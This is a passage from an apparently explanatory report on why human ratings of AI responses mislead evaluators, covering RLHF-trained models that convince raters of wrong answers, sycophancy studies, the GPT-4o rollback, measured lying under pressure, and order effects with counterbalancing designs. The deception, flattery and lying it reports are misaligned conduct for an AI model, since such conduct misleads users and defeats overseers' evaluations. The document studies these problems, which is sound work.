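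The programming task also shows that agreement between raters can exceed their accuracy. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with whether the program passed two very simple tests, and only 0.49 with whether it was correct. The raters mostly wrote simple tests themselves, so a faulty program that passed simple tests could easily fool them.

The claim that ordinary training causes this is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The model being trained was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore still teach the model to sound right, but could do little to make its answers correct. When they reran the version with the general reward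 model, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many developers truncate long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check long documents. The critics are persuasive about training, because a developer would normally try to make the questions answerable. But they did not repeat the human study, and their objections don't explain why raters in that study, who had the passage in front of them, approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were better.

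This matters for comparisons between models because a response can win approval by being correct or by being convincingly wrong:

approval = accuracy × (share of correct answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Suppose model E is right 70% of the time and model F 60%, and raters approve 95% of the correct answers from both. Suppose they also approve 41.0% of E's wrong answers and 65.1% of F's, which are the rates in the table's first row. Overall, they would approve 79% of E's answers and 83% of F's. The less accurate model gets the higher approval rate, and adding more raters of the same kind would not change that.

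### Do people reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when criticism would serve them better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated its origins by analysing 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset. People had compared the responses in each pair for helpfulness, and GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features. All else being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. They also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points.

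The same team then wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and had crowd workers, who could not look anything up, choose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could spot a convincing falsehood rather than whether users enjoy agreement.

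Agreeing with the user is also sometimes the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this dataset and two others, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. It found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A correlation between agreement and ratings therefore overstates the bias unless researchers first separate users who were right from those who were wrong.

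Users may be less critical when the subject is their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 9% higher for quality. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues again report less willingness to repair the conflict.

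It is harder to say whether those users were worse off, because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and people who say they will apologise may not do it. In a companion experiment, 804 people read invented conflicts based on cases in which online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. Sycophantic replies again got 9% higher quality ratings. This time the replies contradicted an outside judgement, although it came only from online readers.

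People notice heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Quality ratings rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell at the two most flattering levels. If raters penalise only obvious flattery, training on their scores could still encourage subtler flattery.

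### The more accurate assistant gets lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ratings with several measures of performance. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a baseline with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. On neutral general-knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first persona, 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mild sycophant and 8.7% for the strong one.

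Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the personas. On average, they rated the accuracy-first persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strong sycophant 4.47. The accuracy-first persona also scored lowest for satisfaction, and below the baseline for trust (3.73 against 4.26). Ratings of the baseline and the strong sycophant did not differ significantly, although the baseline was almost seven times as accurate under pressure. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a modest difference.

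People rated conversations about matters of opinion, while the accuracy figures came from a separate test, so the result doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers. The personas also differed in both warmth and willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain can't say which lowered the ratings. Still, the result qualifies the earlier finding that crowd workers trusted assertive responses. Those workers' own views were not at stake, whereas an assistant that firmly disagrees with its user may lose approval.

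In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails each and revised them using feedback from one persona. An AI grader scored the final emails, which did not differ significantly in quality. The differences from the baseline were under 0.05 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The task may have been too easy for the quality of the advice to matter.

### Satisfied users and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's sycophancy problem in April 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings misleading a developer. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

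The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before launch, the model's results on standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive feedback from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

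User ratings were used both in training and in the check before release. If users reward flattery, the behaviour that training has increased will also tend to pass the check, so the check can't serve as independent evidence. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the expert testers had noticed a change in tone but had not identified sycophancy as the problem. The company promised to add a sycophancy test and said it would block launches over behavioural concerns even when user tests looked good.

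*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Claude, suggests that the timing of a rating matters. It used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Each kind had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

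So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower where users had followed the AI's advice or used its words and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had drafted. People may be able to judge such help better once they have seen the consequences. But the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

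Helpful features can also be unpleasant to use. In an experiment described in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants who got prompts that made them analyse a task and make decisions while working with an AI performed better than others but rated the AI as less helpful. A developer who used only the ratings would have removed the prompts, even though they improved people's work.

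### What helps raters who cannot check?

One remedy is to use expert raters, who noticed problems that others missed in both the assertiveness study and OpenAI's tests. But neither case shows how much of this was due to their expertise. Hosking and his co-authors knew what they were looking for and checked carefully, and the same advantages might have helped a crowd worker just as much. Expertise also helps less when the question is whether a reply was kind or wise, as the disagreements among psychiatrists showed.

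Access to sources helps only if raters have time to read them. Wen and colleagues used passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Reading one takes around 15 minutes, but raters had only three. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, which suggests that careful readers can usually find the answer. But those readers were not shown a model's arguments for a wrong answer, so the comparison does not show how much extra time alone would help.

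Narrower questions make it harder for raters to overlook one bad sentence in a response that seems good overall. *Averaging Bias* (2026) concludes that people's judgements of whether a whole summary is faithful to its source do not hold sentence by sentence. To check its automated judges, the study had an annotator compare 492 sentences from 100 summaries with the source documents. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The study supports breaking up the task, but it didn't test whether doing so makes raters more accurate. A narrow question is also not enough by itself, since the crowd workers who overlooked errors in assertive responses were answering a yes/no question about factual accuracy.

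Developers can instead change how the response is worded. When Smyth and co-workers adjusted explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. If the model is confident but wrong, the adjusted wording will mislead people.

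*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warning labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them. An evaluator who measured only perceptions, such as how objective the chatbot seemed, could have wrongly concluded that the labels protected people.

If evaluators know the correct answers to some items, they can measure how easily each model fools the raters and correct for it. Rearranging the approval formula gives:

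accuracy = (approval − share of wrong answers approved) / (share of correct answers approved − share of wrong answers approved)

For model E, that is (0.788 − 0.41)/(0.95 − 0.41), or 70%. For F it is (0.830 − 0.651)/(0.95 − 0.651), or 60%, so E correctly ranks above F. The evaluator must estimate the shares separately for each model, using items like those in the main test. When raters approve wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes useless.

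The best way to assess helpfulness is to measure what users achieve. An evaluator could randomly assign people to different assistants, then score their work without knowing which assistant each person used. Ratings would still be useful for learning whether people felt respected or would use the assistant again, which matters because even an accurate assistant can't help people who don't want to use it.

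### What a rating can show about honesty

To separate honesty from accuracy, Ren and colleagues collected more than one response from each model. First, a prompt gave the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers then asked about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions when the answer was yes or no. A language model identified the position each response took, and a program compared the positions. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, the researchers recorded no belief and did not count the response given under pressure as a lie.

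Among ten models from early 2025 or before, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Raters who checked only factual accuracy under neutral conditions could have concluded that the models trained with more computing power were more honest.

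People can contribute to such a test if they read both the pressured response and the neutral answers, because they can then judge whether the two conflict. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts on lying matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. A conflict supports the claim that the model contradicted its usual answer under pressure. To call it a lie, the evaluator also has to rule out innocent reasons for the change, such as new evidence in the prompt, which the researchers deliberately kept out of the benchmark.

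Raters who see only one response can report that it sounds sincere, that it contradicts itself or, with a reliable source and enough time, that a particular statement is false. None of these observations establishes whether the model was honest. An admission of uncertainty doesn't either, because a model could express doubt about something it consistently answers correctly when asked directly.

Omissions are even harder to judge. If the shop's chatbot says that the heater passed a safety test in 2021 but leaves out the 2024 recall, its statement may be entirely true. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so it would not record a lie. A rater who had seen the model describe the recall in a neutral conversation could recognise the omission as misleading, but would still have to judge whether the chatbot should have mentioned it.

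## Do ratings depend on the order in which outputs are shown?

Raters may score the same response differently depending on what they have just read, even if they know all the relevant facts. An order effect is a change in a score caused by when or where an item appeared rather than by its content. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as scoring translations or labelling tweets. No published experiment seems to have varied the order in which people rated the safety of current models' responses.

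### Six ways order could matter

Suppose a rater has just read an answer with working instructions for a weapon and rated its harm a 5. The next answer is mildly insulting and would get a 2 if rated on its own.

| Mechanism | What the rater does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Compares the insult with the weapon instructions | The insult scores below 2 |
| Assimilation or anchoring | Starts from the 5 and adjusts too little | The insult scores above 2 |
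| Expecting labels to alternate | Thinks a second unsafe answer in a row is unlikely | The rater leans towards "safe" |
| Calibration | Learns the range of harm while working | Early scores stay near the middle and later ones spread out |
| Fatigue | Reads later answers less carefully | The rater misses harm or falls back on a habitual score |
| Left/right preference | Favours one side of the screen when comparing two answers | The answer on that side wins more often |

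Contrast and anchoring shift scores in opposite directions. If some raters show contrast and others show anchoring, the average effect could be zero even though the previous answer influenced every score. Contrast and the expectation of alternating labels shift scores in the same direction, so they are hard to tell apart in data.

### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for these effects with a regression:

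score = β0 + β1 × previous score + β2 × reference score + error

The reference score is an expert's judgement of the item or the average of many workers' scores. It controls for the score the item deserves, so β1 should be zero if the previous score has no influence. A positive β1 suggests anchoring, and a negative one suggests contrast or an expectation that labels will alternate. For tasks with two possible answers, the researchers used a version that predicts the log-odds of each answer.

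In both of the two-answer tasks, β1 was negative once Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who had given the same answer throughout. It was −0.51 when workers judged which of two events happened first. This means that on an item that could go either way, a worker with no general leaning toward either answer would repeat the previous answer about 44% of the time instead of 50%. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, β1 was −0.19, which implies about 48%. Mathur and colleagues could not say whether the cause was contrast or workers expecting the answers to alternate. Contrast seems an odd explanation for the task about which event came first, because there is no scale on which one item could make the next look milder.

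In the translation task, workers scored machine translations in batches of 100, using a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much of the original meaning each one kept. Among the most reliable workers, β1 was 0.030, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whose scores had failed quality checks, it was 0.192. For the reliable workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because people rely less on the previous score as they get used to the scale.

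Averaging scores from more workers did not remove the effect. With one worker's score per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poor one. With the average of 15 workers' scores, the difference was still 0.12. All the workers on a batch saw the same order, so the preceding translation shifted all their scores in the same direction. If each worker had seen a different order, these errors would have tended to cancel.

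The size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison behind the 0.12 does not adjust for the translations' actual quality, and because each batch had only one order, better translations may have followed good ones by chance. The regression adjusts for quality using an average score from workers who also all saw the translations in the same order. That average contains some of the bias, so β1 is probably too low.

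Mathur and colleagues did not expect the bias to change the ranking of translation systems, because the systems appeared in random order. They were more concerned about scores for individual translations, which researchers use to analyse errors and to train automatic metrics. In a fourth task, workers rated news headlines for emotions, and the reliable workers showed no clear effect. They rated each headline for several emotions, so other ratings came between two scores for the same emotion, such as anger. This may have weakened the influence of the earlier score.

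Raters sometimes suspect that order has affected their scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had annotators score texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them scored 250 texts again four months later. One of the two said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text lower, which would be a contrast effect. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. However, annotators had strongly disagreed on most of the 250 texts the first time, so large changes were likely anyway. The researchers did not test whether the preceding texts explained the changes.

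### Learning what counts as a high score

The first item in a batch is hard to score because the rater doesn't yet know how extreme the others will be. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with circles of five sizes. Each of 240 workers saw the circles one at a time and judged where each ranked in size within the set, using ten bands from the lowest 10% to the highest. Workers could not change earlier answers. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

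A circle's average score was closer to the middle of the scale when it was shown first. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher.

The researchers propose a simple model of a rater who relies only on the items seen so far:

score = r / (t + 1)

Here t is the item's position in the sequence and r is its rank among the items up to that point, counting from the lowest. Suppose a rater scores five answers for harm in this way:

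| Position | True harm rank (5 = worst) | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last answer is more harmful than the first but gets a lower score, because the rater had nothing to compare the first one with. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers circles in the same order, with the last circle larger than the first. Afterwards, 25 workers correctly remembered which of the two was larger, but 16 of those 25 had scored them in the wrong order.

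In another experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles followed by five large ones, while 25 others saw the same five large circles twice. The first group gave the last five circles an average rating of 8.99 out of 10, while the second group gave the same circles 6.78.

Safety ratings probably depend less than circle ratings on the range of items that raters have seen. Wang and Pananjady told their workers to judge each circle against the rest of the set and to hold no prior beliefs about size, so the task required a relative scale. Safety raters work from a rubric, and experienced ones already have some idea of what a very harmful answer looks like. But raters may still compare answers with each other to interpret labels such as "moderately harmful", especially in the first few ratings.

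One remedy is to show raters an example with a score attached, but raters can then anchor on that score. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowd workers to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a given score of 100. When workers rated both qualities on one screen, the average score was 72.94 with the reference and 58.92 without it.

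| Intraclass correlation | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, both questions on one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Coherence, both questions on one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons. This could be because the reference gave workers a sensible common scale or because it pulled them all towards the same arbitrary number. Santhanam and colleagues also could not tell whether the reference text or the number 100 caused the change. The same doubt applies to the scored examples that safety raters see in training.

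### Do raters find less harm later in a batch?

The closest evidence to safety rating comes from a study of tweet labelling. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 annotators, who each marked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The 3,000 tweets were split into 60 batches, and 15 people labelled each batch. By the fiftieth tweet, hate-speech labels were about 2.8 percentage points less common than at the start, and offensive-language labels about 4.5 points less.

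The researchers suggest that fatigue or boredom may explain the decline. Calibration could also explain it if annotators became less easily shocked after reading many unpleasant tweets. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because each tweet appeared in the same position for all 15 annotators.

This flaw also makes the decline itself less certain. Only 60 different tweets appeared in any one position, so more of the hateful ones may have landed near the start by chance. The published standard errors are about the size they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent. But the 15 labels for one tweet are far from independent, because some tweets are much more plainly hateful than others. The agreement figures for these data suggest that the share of annotators who found a tweet hateful varied between tweets with a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. With that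 much variation, the standard error would double, and the hate-speech trend would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. The steeper trend for offensive language would probably remain significant, but only just. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could have produced the downward slopes.

### The order of the questions

The same tweets also provide evidence about the order of questions within an item. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had randomly assigned the annotators to five versions of the task:

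| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet on two screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet on two screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

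The layout changed the share of tweets labelled hate speech by up to 6.7 percentage points, more than twice the estimated decline over 50 tweets. Annotators used each label least often when both were on the same screen. On that screen they ticked whichever labels applied, so they may have ticked one and moved on, while separate screens made them answer each question.

Annotators labelled more tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech question came first. The difference was 1.4 percentage points when the questions alternated and 1.7 points when annotators went through all the tweets twice, once for each question. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as significant, but it is only about twice its standard error if every label is treated as independent. The standard error is probably larger than that, because each annotator supplied up to 50 labels. They also describe their earlier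 experiment, in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Annotators who haven't yet been able to label a tweet offensive may use the hate-speech label to express disapproval. Similarly, raters using a safety rubric could give a rude or inaccurate answer a higher harm score if the question about harm comes before those about rudeness and accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbot responses, although many safety studies ask several questions about each one.

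### Left or right?

When raters compare two answers, an evaluator can show the pair twice, swapping their positions the second time. A rater who chooses the answer on the left both times has chosen the same position but a different answer.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 75 crowd workers each compare 15 pairs of model-written answers. Workers saw each pair in both orders and chose the more coherent answer each time. On average, they chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the position, first or second, with the higher figure. Choosing at random would give about 25% for each position.

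The 20% figure does not show that people prefer one side. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs in both orders:

| Rater | Left both times | Right both times | Same answer both times | Choices for the left answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent rater | 15 | 15 | 70 | 50% |
| Rater who favours the left | 25 | 5 | 70 | 60% |

Two raters can each contradict themselves on 30 pairs when only one of them has a position bias. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often raters chose each position twice when shown a pair in both orders. For people, Koo and colleagues report only the figure for the position chosen twice more often. Their workers also had to open answer A before answer B, so any preference could have been for the answer they read first. Automated judges can be less consistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026)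 reports that four of them chose the same position twice in 24% to 53% of pairs, counting both positions.

If model A's answer is always on the left, any preference raters have for the left side increases A's share of wins. If each model appears on each side equally often, the preference doesn't favour either model overall, but it can still hide a real difference between them because some votes depend on position instead of content.

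### A million votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena provides a much larger test of contrast. Visitors to the website see two anonymous models' answers side by side and can vote for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

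In 916,214 votes, voters showed no sign of being harsher just after seeing a strong model. The website chose the models, so voters could not have influenced the strength of the previous pair. For each extra 100 rating points for the better model in that pair, the share of "both are bad" votes fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an increase of about 0.07 points, so even a 300-point difference would probably add no more than 0.2 percentage points.

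This is good evidence against a large contrast effect on Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't rule one out in safety ratings. A model's overall rating is only a rough guide to the quality of a particular answer. The previous pair usually answered a different prompt, and the voter may have seen it days earlier. A safety rater who scores a dangerous answer and then, a minute later, a mild one to the same prompt can compare them much more directly.

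Over longer periods, voters did become harsher. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month from an average of 17.1%. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the website.

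The comparisons were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes for one of the two answers showed no trend. Chen and colleagues think voters' standards rose as they got used to better models, though the researchers had no record of which other AI systems the voters had used. This rise may be the same kind of calibration as in the circle experiments, but over months instead of minutes.

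These votes were about general quality, but raters' standards for harm could also become stricter as models improve, or more tolerant as raters get used to chatbots. Either change would make it risky to compare a harm score from 2024 with one from 2026, even on the same scale. The public log also records which side each voter chose, so researchers should be able to check whether voters favour the left or the right.

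### How large could the effects be in safety ratings?

Without direct evidence, estimates for safety ratings have to be borrowed from other tasks. Suppose a rater alternates between answers from models A and B, whose true average harm scores are 1.8 and 2.2. If the previous score pulls on the next one as in the regression, the measured gap is:

measured gap = 0.4 / (1 + β1)

An order effect of 0.03, as found for translations, shrinks the gap from 0.40 to 0.39, while a contrast effect of −0.10 widens it to 0.44. Neither would change the conclusion of a study with three raters, which already has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

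Individual scores are more vulnerable to order effects. In the red-teaming study by Ford and colleagues, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 0.1 points. That could move some ratings from 1 to 2, the study's cut-off for a successful attack, but it won't cause a harmless answer to be rated as dangerous.

Showing all of one model's answers before the other's could bias the comparison more. Suppose a rater labels 50 answers from model A and then 50 from model B, and harmful labels become rarer over time at the rate estimated for hate speech. B's harm rate would be about 2.9 points too low because its answers came later. If A's answers were also much more harmful than B's, the contrast could lower B's harm rate further.

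The direction of an order effect is harder to predict than its size. Contrast effects may be stronger in safety ratings than in translation ratings, because raters remember a shocking answer longer than a clumsy sentence. Trained raters with a detailed rubric should be less affected. Fatigue seems more likely to hide harm than to exaggerate it, at least for cautious models, because when nearly every answer deserves a 1, a tired rater probably gives a 1 out of habit.

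Evaluators could learn more from ratings they already have. For example, if Ford and colleagues recorded the order in which each annotator saw the responses, they could fit the regression from the translation study to their existing scores.

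## What does counterbalancing fix, and what does it leave?

Counterbalancing means giving different raters different orders, so that each model appears equally often in each position. This removes any advantage a model gets from appearing early or late. It doesn't stop one answer from influencing the score of the next, which can bias a comparison even when the orders are balanced.

### One shuffled order or many

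The simplest scheme is to shuffle the answers separately for each rater. Shuffling them once and showing everyone the same order is easier, but it leaves a bias in the scores of individual answers. Suppose each score has three parts:

score = deserved score + β × (previous score − average score) + noise

Suppose β is −0.10, a mild contrast effect, and the average score is 2. If every rater sees an answer that deserves a 2 right after a 5, each rater's score for it shifts by −0.10 × (5 − 2), or −0.3 points. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, averaging 12 raters reduces that to 0.23 and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.08, but the shift stays at −0.3.

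When each rater has a separate order, a given answer usually follows a different one for each rater, so the shifts caused by the preceding scores mostly cancel. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the shifts leave an error of about 0.03 points in the average of 12 raters.

A shared order distorts comparisons between models less. Over 50 prompts, each model's answers will follow a mix of harmful and harmless ones, so the typical error in the difference between two models is only about 0.02 points.

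### Balanced orders for two, three and four models

When each rater scores only a few answers, random ordering can put one model first more often than the other, so researchers assign the orders deliberately. For two models they use an AB/BA design, in which half the raters see A's answer first and half see B's first. Suppose raters get tired and find 0.2 points less harm in whatever they see second. B then looks 0.2 points too safe relative to A among raters who see A first, and 0.2 points too harmful among raters who see B first. Averaging the two groups' differences between A and B cancels these errors.

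The evaluator has to average the ratings within each group first, then average the two group means, so that both orders count equally. If 40 of 50 raters saw A first, perhaps because some of those assigned to see B first dropped out, an average over all 50 would still make B look 0.12 points too safe.

Three models have six possible orders:

| First Latin square | Second Latin square |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C, B |
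| B, C, A | B, A, C |
| C, A, B | C, B, A |

A Latin square is a set of orders in which each model appears once in each position. One square balances the positions, but not which model comes right before which. In the left-hand column, B comes right after A twice and never right after C. If A often gives shocking answers, B's scores will be affected more than C's. With all six orders, each model comes right after each of the others twice.

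Researchers often call these Williams designs, after the statistician E. J. Williams. In *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, Williams (1949) showed that an even number of models needs only as many orders as there are models, while an odd number needs twice as many. Five models need ten of the 120 possible orders, and eight models need eight of 40,320. For four models, Penn State's *15.3*, a course page on trials in which people receive several treatments in turn, gives the orders ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. The number of raters should be a multiple of the number of orders.

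These designs are "balanced for first-order carry-over", which is the influence of the immediately preceding answer on a rating. Balance lets researchers estimate that influence and adjust for it, but a plain average of the scores still contains some of it.

### Half of the carry-over gap remains

In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive what an AB/BA design estimates. They write about survey experiments in political science, but the algebra applies to any pair of scores.

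Suppose one model's answer is more harmful than another's and should score τ points higher. Let π1 and π2 be the average scores that the less harmful answer would get in first and second position without any carry-over. Seeing the more harmful answer first shifts the less harmful one's score by a, and seeing the less harmful answer first shifts the more harmful one's score by b.

| Raters | First score | Second score |
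|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer first | π1 + τ | π2 + a |
| Harmless answer first | π1 | π2 + τ + b |

Among the first scores, the difference between the harmful and the harmless answer is τ, the true difference. Nobody has seen the other answer yet, so this is an ordinary between-subject comparison. Among the second scores, the difference is τ + b − a. Liu and Zhang call b − a the carry-over gap and write it as δ. Pooling both positions gives the average of the two differences:

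pooled difference = τ + δ/2

Fatigue and other general changes between positions disappear, because π1 and π2 cancel. Half of the carry-over gap remains, however many raters take part.

Suppose the harmful answer deserves a 3.0 and the harmless one a 2.0:

| Carry-over | Harmful answer, shown second | Harmless answer, shown second | Difference in first scores | Difference in second scores | Pooled difference |
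|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Contrast (b = +0.4, a = −0.4) | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Assimilation (b = −0.4, a = +0.4) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Same shift for both (+0.4) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With contrast, the gap is 0.8 and the balanced design overstates the difference by 40%. With assimilation of the same size, it understates the difference by 40%. The bias disappears only in the last case, where carry-over has the same size and sign in both directions.

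For counterbalancing to work, the average carry-over must be the same number in both directions (Ho and Min, 2025, *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*). Ho and Min call this "symmetric" carry-over. Textbooks often use the same word more loosely, which can mislead. Contrast is symmetric in the everyday sense, since each answer pushes the other away by 0.4 points, but it doesn't meet the condition because the two shifts have opposite signs and add up.

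Whether 1.4 is the wrong figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is how harmful people find each answer on its own, which is how a chatbot's users normally see it, the correct figure is 1.0. But seeing both answers may help raters notice a real danger they would otherwise miss. In that case the larger difference would measure harm more accurately, though it still would not predict how other people would score either answer alone.

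### When the first answer changes the rater

Ho and Min list two further conditions for the second scores to give the true difference. The groups must still be comparable when they reach the second answer, and any change over time must affect both conditions equally. In one of their examples, a cancer treatment keeps alive some very sick patients who would have died in the control group. The two groups then differ in health when they switch treatments, even though the researchers assigned them at random.

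Something similar could happen in safety ratings if sensitive raters quit after reading a disturbing answer. Raters who began with the harmful model and stayed would be unusually tolerant, and would give the other model low harm scores. Evaluators can check for this by comparing dropout rates between the two orders.

Ho and Min also imagine an opioid painkiller that causes severe withdrawal pain. Patients who take it before the placebo go through withdrawal during the placebo period. In the example, the regulator concludes from this trial that the drug increases pain. But by Ho and Min's own formula, the pooled result would make the drug look better than it is, because withdrawal adds pain to the placebo scores. The example still supports their argument that random order can't fix unequal carry-over, but it also shows that the direction of the bias is easy to get wrong.

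### Letting a model follow itself

In AB/BA and Williams designs, a model never follows itself, so the most harmful model can only follow a milder one, which makes contrast most likely to raise its score. Penn State describes "strongly balanced" designs, in which each treatment follows itself as often as it follows any other. For two models, the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA have this property.

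These orders remove the bias if the effect depends only on the previous answer. Suppose a harmful answer lowers the next rating by 0.4 points and a harmless answer raises it by 0.4. Both models' answers then follow the same mix of harmful and harmless answers, so the shifts cancel and the design gives the true difference of 1.0.

Contrast may instead depend on how much two neighbouring answers differ. A harmful answer might seem normal after another harmful answer and worse than usual only after a harmless one. The four orders would then give 1.3, which is better than the 1.4 from AB/BA but still too high.

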